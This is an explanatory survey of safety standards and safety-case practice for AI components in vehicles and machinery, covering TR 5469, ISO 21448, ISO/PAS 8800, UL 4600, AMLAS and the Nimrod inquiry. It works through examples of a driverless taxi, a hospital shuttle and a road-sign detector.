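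TR 5469 also grades how the AI is used, and its example table links the grade to whether the AI may keep learning.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety-related system | No |
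| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Isolated from the safety function, with no effect on it | Possible |

Fewer systems qualify for level D than it may seem. Suppose the cart has a conventional protective stop and a separate route planner that keeps learning in service. If the planner learns to take short cuts through busy aisles, the stop has to act more often. TR 5469 gives this kind of change as an example of level C, where its table allows only learning completed during development. The main text is less strict, advising developers to consider systems that change their own behaviour "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. Neither passage is binding, but TR 5469 offers no worked-out method for in-service learning in a safety function, and its introduction warns that continuous improvement undermines verification as behaviour moves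 away from what engineers tested.

For Class II components, TR 5469 recommends examining three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training), and producing outputs. At each stage, the developer identifies desirable properties, finds methods that address them and sets acceptance criteria. The developer then has to show, in an overall argument, that meeting the criteria makes the risk tolerable.

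One of its examples is similar to the warehouse cart. A mobile platform's cameras feed a network that estimates the distance to everything in view, and the platform stops if something is too near. The network is Class II at level A1. The developer has to ask whether the training images match the warehouse, how the output changes with small disturbances in the image, and when testing is complete. The example lists kinds of measurement, from single pixels to whole data sets, but gives no pass marks, so the developer and the assessor have to set them.

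### Ladkin's criticism

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objects that TR 5469 starts from too narrow a view of AI. In the wording he quotes, a model stores knowledge and a separate algorithm uses it to produce something like a prediction. The algorithm resembles a software library, so existing methods can handle it.

Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the controls so that a pilot could fly normally even after some control surfaces stopped working. The network's output changed the commands to the aircraft instead of answering a query, so a wrong command could cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 doesn't adequately address the safety of such controllers, and he would require them to be accurate on all inputs within the conditions they are meant for.

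The published text differs from the wording Ladkin quotes. It describes a model that computes information from its parameters and inputs. That information could include flight commands, which somewhat weakens his objection to the word "prediction". His broader point still holds, because TR 5469 acknowledges in a note that its three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions, and those loops define an adaptive controller. Given this omission and the usage table's limits on learning, TR 5469 has no method that fits the F-15's controller.

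### The successor documents

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is turning TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. One part will contain requirements, another guidance and a third worked examples. The part with the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

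The next edition of IEC 61508 will depend on the TS 22440 series, so the series matters more than its status suggests. In BSI's copy of the draft, the standard applies to Class I software as it stands, and to Class II software together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the new edition. Until it appears, a maker who wants to certify a trained model in a safety function has to work with the 2010 edition and the non-binding advice of TR 5469.

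## Hazards that arise without a fault

The cart that runs into a crouching worker has no fault in the sense of IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Its camera works, its code runs as intended, and the network calculates its score correctly, but the score is a poor guide to whether someone is there. Any system that interprets camera or radar data can fail this way, because people and objects appear in more forms than a designer can list or a training set can include.

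ISO 26262 deals with faults that make a system depart from its intended function. It assumes that the function itself is safe, so it doesn't cover hazards that arise without a fault. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) does. Safety of the intended functionality is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings, from emergency braking to driverless cars. It leaves out airbags and stability control, which engineers already have well-established ways to test.

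### From a weakness to a crash

ISO 21448 calls a weakness in the design a *functional insufficiency*. The specification may be incomplete, as when nobody decided what the car should do at an uncommon road sign, or the technology may be too limited, as when a sensor's range is too short. Either weakness can go unnoticed for years until a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a scenario, sets off a dangerous reaction. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led the system to misread that sign in that place.

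A triggering condition can be ordinary. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. The system works on a straight road, but a slower car ahead on a bend triggers the weakness. Bends and slow cars are both common, and the danger comes from the combination.

Harm also requires that someone is in the way and that nobody intervenes in time. A driver can contribute by misusing the system. For example, ISO 21448 treats switching on a motorway function in a town, where it ignores stop signs, as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep doesn't cause the system's error but can no longer correct it.

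### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car would behave dangerously in them.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: the radar loses a slower car on a bend, and the developers know it |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4: nobody thought of the scenario, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody thought of the scenario, and the car would fail |

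Developers work to shrink areas 2 and 3. They use analysis and testing to find unknown scenarios, change the design to make known dangerous scenarios safe, and then test again. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

The four areas describe one version of one system. The slower car on the bend is in area 2 if the system has a narrow radar and in area 1 if it has a wide one. Retraining can therefore move scenarios between areas, including from safe to dangerous.

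### The operational design domain and its edges

A maker can also limit the scenarios a car will meet by restricting its operational design domain. The limits may concern the car's surroundings or the car itself, such as the capability of its sensors. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". The domain therefore records where the maker intends the car to work, and the evidence that it does has to come from testing.

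A limit on the car's operating conditions is useful only if the car can detect when it is close to that limit. A satellite receiver and a map can show whether the car is still in the permitted district, and speed and time of day are just as easy to check. Fog is harder because the maker has to choose a measure of it, set a limit and give the car a way to estimate the fog. The estimate may have to come from the camera that the fog is degrading.

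The car must also react before it reaches the edge of its domain. Suppose a maker has tested its car down to 100 metres of visibility. If fog can halve visibility in a minute and finding somewhere to stop takes a minute, the car has to start looking when visibility falls to 200 metres. At level 3 automation, a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system has to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, for example by parking at the roadside. A level 5 system has no domain limits to monitor.

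These limits exclude only what somebody thought to exclude. For example, a domain might be defined as "city streets, up to 50 km/h, no snow, visibility above 200 metres", which would still include a street where a man is carrying a mattress across the road.

### The man with the mattress

Suppose a driverless taxi encounters a man carrying a mattress that hides his head, arms and most of his body, so the camera image shows a pale rectangle with feet. Early in development, the developers identify failing to brake for a pedestrian as a hazard. They also set an *acceptance criterion*, which states how much risk may remain, such as no more pedestrian collisions per million kilometres than careful human drivers have.

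Next, they search for weaknesses and triggering conditions. An engineer lists things that change a person's outline, including umbrellas, wheelchairs and large objects. The mattress is only a potential triggering condition until someone shows that it leads to dangerous behaviour. On a test track, the taxi detects an ordinary pedestrian at 40 metres but the man with the mattress at only 15.

At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking at 7 m/s², the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop, so it would hit him at about 32 km/h. The scenario has moved from area 3 to area 2. The developers also have to describe it precisely, because *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the triggering condition for a missed object includes any other contributing factors, such as bad weather. For example, the taxi might do better at noon than at dusk.

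ISO 21448 lists several kinds of remedy. The developers could modify the system by adding training images or a laser scanner that reacts to any solid object. They could restrict the function by limiting the taxi's speed, since at 30 km/h it stops in about 9 metres, which leaves a margin of 6. Handing control to a driver would be too slow here, even if the taxi had one. The specification also needs a rule that the taxi leave more room for a man behind a mattress than for other pedestrians, even when it detects him perfectly, because he can't see it coming.

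After the change, the developers update the specification, repeat the analysis and test the scenario again. If the taxi now stops every time, the scenario belongs in area 1 for the conditions tested. If it still sometimes fails, they have to estimate the remaining risk, which depends on how often the taxi will meet such people. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that triggering conditions and scenarios are generally not independent. Across the whole city, one pedestrian in 10,000 might carry something that large, but outside a furniture shop on a Saturday it might be one in 100, and parked vans there also hide people from the camera. Multiplying citywide averages would therefore understate the risk.

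The next steps are tests for unknown scenarios, a release decision, and monitoring in service. The monitoring step is fairly new, since the 2019 version of ISO 21448 had no clause on operation.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained models

Developers can use ISO 21448 to find that a detector is too weak, but it gives little detail on how to build a better one from data. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers that work. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO produces faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and its scope includes functions outside ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), for example, applies it to a model that estimates a battery's charge.

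The specification sets no pass/fail threshold. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for ISO to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead build a safety argument for their own project and support it with the documents, or *work products*, that they produce at each stage.

ISO sells the specification, but BSI has published a free worked example. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the process once to a camera-based road sign detector and quotes the requirements at each stage.

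Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also report any part of the input range where the model falls short, so that engineers working on other parts of the project can compensate. In the example, the vehicle-level analysis sets a maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which leads to three safety requirements, two machine-learning requirements and five data requirements.

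| Label | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of them |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, avoid reporting one in more than 99% of images |
| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| MLR1 | Score at least 0.90 for stop signs on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors |
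| MLR2 | Keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| DR1 | Use images representative of those from the vehicle's own camera |
| DR2 | Include only signs found on UK roads |
| DR3 | Draw each label's box around the whole sign, even where something hides part of it |
| DR4 | Use equal numbers of samples for every sign in the British regulations |
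| DR5 | Include samples for every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 |

SR1 and SR2 are measured per image, but the danger depends on errors per sign. A detector could average 95% by recognising 19 of every 20 signs in all their images and the twentieth in none, and the car would then drive past one stop sign in 20. At ten images a second, SR2 would allow one false stop sign every ten seconds, so the car has to wait for several detections before it brakes. Waiting helps with momentary errors but not with an advertising board that the detector misreads in every image. Hawkins leaves the number of images needed per sign to the system architect.

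*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a related criticism of the specification itself. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, existing standards don't achieve this for level 3 cars. The example has the same gap, because Hawkins doesn't say how many missed signs are permissible or how 95% follows from that number.

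ISO/PAS 8800 requires a planned life cycle for data sets, including an analysis of how shortcomings in the data could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Hawkins starts with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken in Germany. The developers remove signs that British roads don't use, merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class, and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic images, some from a generative model, and check a random sample.

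DR5 is more demanding than it looks because the listed conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each sign type in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection contains. Some combinations won't be viable, but synthetic images would still have to fill many of the gaps, and they contain only effects that somebody chose to model. The example also has no step for adding British signs that German roads lack, so a developer who copied it would not meet DR4.

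**Design and architecture.** The developers must justify their choice of technology and choose measures to limit the effect of the model's errors. Hawkins uses a common type of detector and starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck. The developers train many versions, discard those that fail the two machine-learning requirements, choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, and log their reasons. Separate software rejects images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, before they reach the detector. A rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state, so the software also monitors one edge of the operational design domain. It would not reject a sharp, bright picture of something unfamiliar, such as the man with the mattress.

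In verification and validation, each test case needs a pass/fail criterion. People who did not work on the model assemble the verification images and deliberately include difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The testers then add increasing amounts of artificial haze. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

That result could set a limit on the domain, since Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. But 0.5 is a setting in image-editing software, so somebody has to work out which real fog it corresponds to, and the car has to recognise that fog on the road. The developers then validate the detector by confirming that it meets its safety requirements as part of the whole vehicle.

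The developers begin the assurance argument when they write the first requirements and extend it at each stage, so that the data checks and haze tests each support a particular claim. The argument becomes part of the vehicle's safety case.

### Retraining and in-service learning under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins stops at verification, so the example doesn't work through the clause on measures during operation. ISO publishes only that clause's headings, but Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's guide, summarises its content. In that summary, the developers periodically reassess the assurance argument, collect data from vehicles in use, look for drift, and respond with measures that may include retraining. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends using problems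 found in service when deriving the safety requirements. Hawkins quotes a similar rule for data sets.

One heading, "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", describes offline retraining. It does not specify whether the maker's own safety staff or the authority that approved the vehicle gives the re-approval.

No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions in-service learning. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data" as part of the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle, but the headings suggest that this means repeated releases. An August 2024 draft from ISO has a short section on "AI model modification", in an annex that gives guidance but no requirements. A maker whose cars learned between releases would therefore have to devise its own method and defend it.

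ISO/PAS 8800 is also new to many of the people who would use it. In their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed researchers and industry professionals and analysed twelve transcripts from the first round. Some interviewees knew the specification, but their organisations largely lacked formal processes for conforming to it. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is across the industry.

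ISO is working on replacements. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) for definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026) for general requirements. Later parts are to cover particular methods, such as machine learning. Work on a separate technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (DIN, 2026), began in June. The second edition of ISO 21448 has been at the working-draft stage since July, according to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2026). Until these appear, the 2022 and 2024 texts remain current.

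### How much remains unknown

An assessor can check whether the developers looked for triggering conditions, who took part and which methods they used. But nobody can check that the list is complete, because the records don't show which conditions the developers missed. The records would look just as thorough if the engineer who listed umbrellas and wheelchairs hadn't thought of large objects.

Random testing helps because nobody has to imagine each scenario. ISO 34502 (2022), a related standard on testing automated vehicles, has an annex on using constrained random tests to find unknown critical scenarios. But simulated tests can only combine objects that somebody has modelled. They might show that a cyclist, low sun and a wet road are dangerous together, but they can't include a mattress if nobody has modelled one.

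ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, rather than a complete list of scenarios. Developers turn the acceptance criterion into a *validation target*, such as a number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour, and test against it. The standard lets them choose the numbers. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but no limits on how high that risk can be.

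Engineers can estimate the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. Suppose a test fleet drives 10 million kilometres and records 2,000 dangerous reactions, and engineers list the condition that triggered each one. If 60 of those conditions occurred only once, the engineers can use the Good–Turing method, a standard statistical technique, to estimate that about 60 in 2,000, or 3%, of future dangerous reactions will come from conditions not yet on the list. Even if they fix everything on the list, they can still expect a dangerous reaction about every 170,000 kilometres.

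The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble the test driving, so it is a poor guide to driving in a new city or next winter. It also depends on how the engineers sort the events, since they might count a man with a mattress and a woman with a surfboard as one condition or two. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds a similar problem in the standard, which never explicitly defines "hazardous event" and leaves readers to choose between two interpretations. Two teams could therefore report different risks from the same test drive. The estimate also does not show how severe the unknown cases are, and the most severe may be too rare to appear in any affordable amount of testing.

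ISO 21448 requires field monitoring, which is meant to correct these errors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the example of checking whether the release estimate was accurate. If the maker predicted one dangerous reaction per 170,000 kilometres and the fleet has one every 30,000, the estimate was too low, and the maker can restrict the cars while it finds out why.

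Monitoring only works if somebody notices the dangerous reactions. A taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian records no incident if the pedestrian jumps clear. A safety driver's sudden takeover reveals the miss, but a driverless fleet lacks that signal, so the maker needs another source, such as a second type of sensor, complaints from the public, or staff who review samples of the recordings. Monitoring also finds a hazard only after the public has been exposed to it.

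The standards' approach is reasonable, since no method could prove the list complete. It works best for hazards common enough to appear in testing or early service, and is much weaker for rare, severe ones. Retraining weakens it further. Developers can rerun every known scenario on a new version overnight, but they estimated the risk from unknown scenarios using kilometres that the old version drove. They need either new driving or a good argument that the old evidence still applies.

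## The safety case

A safety case contains the maker's reasoning about safety. A maker that wants to use old evidence for a new version has to explain in it why the evidence still applies. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces safety cases to British rules on major chemical hazards in the 1980s. Regulators of nuclear power and air traffic control also require them, and UN rules now require them for driverless vehicles.

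### Claims, argument and evidence

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, match each part of a safety case to a question: claims to "What does safe mean?", arguments to "Why do we think it's safe?" and evidence to "Where's the data?" Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, break a broad claim into sub-claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

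Suppose a driverless shuttle carries patients and visitors around a hospital site. Some of them stand, so it brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 20 km/h, with half a second to react, it needs about 8 metres to stop. A short safety case for pedestrians might look like this:

- **Claim 1.** The shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on the hospital route, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h. *Argument:* it can hit someone only if it detects them late, stops too slowly, or meets them stepping out closer than it can stop.
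  - **Claim 1.1.** It detects pedestrians at least 12 metres away in 999 of every 1,000 encounters. *Evidence:* 3,000 staged approaches without a late detection.
  - **Claim 1.2.** It stops within 8 metres of detecting someone in its path. *Evidence:* braking tests with a full load on a wet road.
  - **Claim 1.3.** It slows down wherever someone could step out less than 8 metres ahead. *Evidence:* a survey of blind corners, and logs of the shuttle's speed at each one.

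*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends the wording "no unreasonable risk" in claim 1 for much the same reason that Guide 51 advises against the term "safety helmet". Claim 1.1 is easy to forget. In the pedestrian example in *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023), the vehicle steers around detected pedestrians and stops if that is impossible. Both actions help only the people whom the vehicle has detected.

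The argument supports the top claim but doesn't prove it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, when true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. If the hospital puts up a bus shelter that hides people from the shuttle, the survey behind claim 1.3 is out of date, so the argument is still valid but no longer sound.

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A recording in which the shuttle fails to detect a child at 6 metres would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that claim 1.1 is false. If all 3,000 staged approaches used adult volunteers, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the tests wouldn't show whether the shuttle detects children. A reviewer might also notice that the shuttle could drag someone whose coat is caught in the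 door. None of the three sub-claims covers that, so the engineers would have to add a fourth.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 first appeared in April 2020 and covered light road vehicles. A second edition followed in March 2022. The third, published on 17 March 2023, added trucks and vehicles that travel in groups. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the third edition as the most recent.

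The standard applies to the "item", which can include outside services and infrastructure that affect safety, according to UL's scope statement (2023). For the shuttle, the item might include the mapping service and the brake inspections as well as the vehicle.

Each clause has a list of *prompt elements*, which are topics for the maker to consider. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the committee graded them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The scope statement includes misleading sensor data, biased training data, inaccurate simulations and foreseeable misuse. One of its examples is a crowd spilling into the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground and traffic signals out. UL says the lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them.

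A maker still has to address a difficult condition after excluding it from the operational design domain. In UL's example, a maker excludes snow, but snow may still fall without warning during a trip. The maker then has to argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the operating area for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. The shuttle's maker would also have to consider what happens if a breakdown leaves the shuttle on its route after dark.

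UL 4600 sets no pass mark, no acceptable level of risk and no required number of test miles. It doesn't cover the ethics of releasing a product or the effectiveness of human supervisors. For example, if a vehicle is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether the driver gets ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough. It also doesn't prescribe a design process. Underwriters Laboratories explained in the first edition that a maker must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to fill it. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the drafting panel, told Mobility Engineering Technology, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it".

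According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the independent assessor mainly performs an audit, so the development team does the detailed technical assessment. For the shuttle, the assessor would confirm that claim 1.1 has evidence attached. It would be mostly up to the development team, which chose the adult volunteers, to judge whether they were a fair test.

### When a measurement contradicts a claim

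A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the system is in service. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and Aaron Kane give a strict version of this definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). A measurement that lacks a threshold or a linked claim is not a safety performance indicator. Passengers care about smooth cornering, but a measure of it is only a performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

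An indicator for Claim 1.1 could use the shuttle's laser scanner, which measures the distance to anything solid. The maker counts the encounters in which the scanner registered a person within 12 metres before the camera's detector did. At 400 pedestrians a day, or 12,000 a month, the claim allows about 12 late detections a month, but the maker counts 30 in November.

The claim is now false, whatever the staged tests showed. Fratrik and Nneji recommend tracing such alerts to their root cause, which may lie in the testing, the operating procedures or the training data. Wagner and Carlan would consider grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause and update the system or the argument. The engineers might find that the detector struggles with dark coats against a low sun. Until they have a better detector, the operator could limit the shuttle to 12 km/h, a speed from which it stops in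 about 3.5 metres. The engineers could then replace the 12 metres in claim 1.1 with 6 and check the November recordings against the new figure.

The threshold has to allow for chance. If the true average is 12 late detections a month, a count of 14 or more will occur in about one month in three. Koopman and Kane make the same point about rare events. If a safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may fall within that allowance, and only the history of the whole fleet can show a trend. This also distinguishes an indicator from a monitor that stops the vehicle, because when an indicator crosses its threshold, there may be nothing useful for one vehicle to do.

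Wagner and Carlan distinguish *lagging* indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from *leading* ones, such as the rate of failed detections. Leading indicators apply to claims deep in the argument and give results early, while lagging indicators apply to claims near the top and take a lot of driving to become informative. But lagging indicators can reveal hazards that nobody thought of. No leading indicator would detect the coat caught in the shuttle's door, because no sub-claim covers it, so the maker would learn of the hazard from an injury.

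### When the item or its training data changes

UL's scope statement covers updates, upgrades, changes in the environment and the effects of flawed training data. UL, the testing company, describes the requirement as an argument that analysis, simulation and road testing are sufficient "for the initial vehicle and each software update". Wagner and Carlan say the standard emphasises analysing how each change affects the safety case. Both descriptions paraphrase the clauses, and neither specifies how much testing a given change needs.

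If the maker retrains the detector on pictures of people in dark coats, the braking tests and the survey of blind corners still apply, but the 3,000 staged approaches don't, because they tested a different model. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes working through such changes in order of difficulty. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers only need to update the figures in the safety case. If it isn't, they first check whether an improvement, such as collecting more data, would make it valid again. Even when all the evidence is still valid, the paper suggests repeating some tests, since the argument may have gaps.

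Software can do part of this work. In what Wagner and Carlan call a live safety case, each claim links to the current version of its evidence, and the software automatically flags the claims that a change affects. It can flag an outdated test report only if somebody recorded the link. If the system learned in service, the evidence for claim 1.1 would become outdated whenever the parameters changed, and there would be no release at which to repeat the tests.

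### ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS

ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, gives guidance on automated driving at levels 3 and 4. It covers vehicle design and testing in more depth than UL 4600. Its table of contents lists a layered safety case, change management during operation and an annex on AI. The specification also has a section on choosing risk acceptance criteria, with a worked quantitative example, whereas UL 4600 leaves acceptable risk out of scope. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) treats the two documents as complementary.

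The specification exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication, including many of the driverless vehicles now in use. ISO has already marked the specification for revision.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is narrower. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present it as a way to build the safety case for a single machine-learning component. One of its developers also wrote the road-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800. The method has six stages, which the shuttle's pedestrian detector would go through as follows:

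| Stage | Work on the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Establish what the shuttle needs from the detector, and where: people at 12 metres, in daylight, on this route |
| 2. Requirements | Translate that into terms a model can meet, such as finding a child who is 80 pixels tall in four of every five images |
| 3. Data | Show that the training and test images include children, wheelchairs and umbrellas in the hospital's light |
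| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and justify the choice of one |
| 5. Verification | Test it on images that played no part in training |
| 6. Deployment | Check that it still finds people at 12 metres when it runs on the shuttle's own camera and computer |

AMLAS provides a fill-in-the-blanks argument pattern for each stage. After a poor result, developers may have to go back one or more stages, for example to collect more pictures of children. Paterson and colleagues report that the method has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace. Like ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so following it won't reveal an error in the 12-metre figure. It is also designed mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples.

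*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. The stages are harder to separate for these systems because the reward, which developers design in stage 4, affects what the system explores and therefore what data it gathers, which is the subject of stage 3. So far the method has been applied only to a running example of a delivery vehicle, and a demonstration on a physical robot is planned.

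### What recent applications found hard

Loba and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the certifier TÜV SÜD, worked on driverless trucks that run between logistics centres. They used the literature and their own experience to derive ten requirements for the structure of a safety argument. One requirement is a separate part that explains the company's terms and assumptions, because the people who build a system know things that an outside assessor doesn't.

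They had trouble deciding which standards to follow because new ones appear often, some compete with each other, and no agreed list exists for automated vehicles. The law was also hard to apply, since engineers have to turn legal wording into technical requirements and courts have rarely ruled on what that wording means for such vehicles. They also acknowledge that the structure of any argument is partly subjective, so two competent teams could produce different safety cases for the same truck.

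In newer end-to-end driving systems, a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that a safety case for these systems can't rest on conformity to standards alone, because validated standards for the technology are lacking. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) finds that existing methods don't work well for models that combine camera images with instructions in words, and proposes new argument patterns. The shuttle example suggests one reason for the poor fit. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 treat detection and braking as separate steps, but an end-to-end model may have no separate detector to test.

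### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", after 30 years of flying, fatally undermined the work. An excerpt from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* names the defence company QinetiQ as the project's independent adviser.

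*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the team left 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft helped to write the case, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

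### Three objections and the replies

**Authors write safety cases to persuade.** Their top claim is that the system is safe, so they look for support and may stop once they have enough. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) attributes the concern about this bias to the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Haddon-Cave shares her concern, and warns that argument diagrams can become self-fulfilling prophecies and that their complexity can give false comfort.

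Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "risk cases", write them in-house and give front-line crews a major role. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). Other defenders propose recording defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) in the case itself, or appointing challengers to look for flaws. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that Leveson gives too much weight to Nimrod and does not show that safety cases fail. It points to published North Sea data on offshore oil and gas.

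Wilkinson is right that one disaster can't show whether safety cases help on the whole, but there is also little evidence that they do. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks which research methods could show whether they work. Appointing people to challenge the safety case seems the most promising remedy, because a team that already believes its system is safe can fill in a list of defeaters as mechanically as a hazard log.

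**Outsiders can't see the evidence.** UL 4600 does not require a maker to show its safety case to the public or any third party, and the assessment report covers conformity, not the contents of the case. Loba and colleagues note that the truck developer Aurora has published the structure of its argument without the supporting evidence, and that other makers' safety reports often only imply an argument. Without the evidence, an outsider can judge whether the reasoning would work but not whether its premises are true.

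Defenders reply that test results contain proprietary information and that the independent assessor can work inside the company. Wagner and Carlan have also published the first nine levels of their template argument because they think safety should not be a competitive advantage. A public template makes it easier to spot a missing branch of the argument, such as one covering the shuttle's doors. It would not show that every test volunteer was an adult, so someone without a stake in the launch still needs access to the test records.

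**Nobody can calculate how much confidence a safety case justifies.** *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried to do this for part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence to reach 95% confidence in the overall claim. One method multiplies the confidences, and 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The other adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%.

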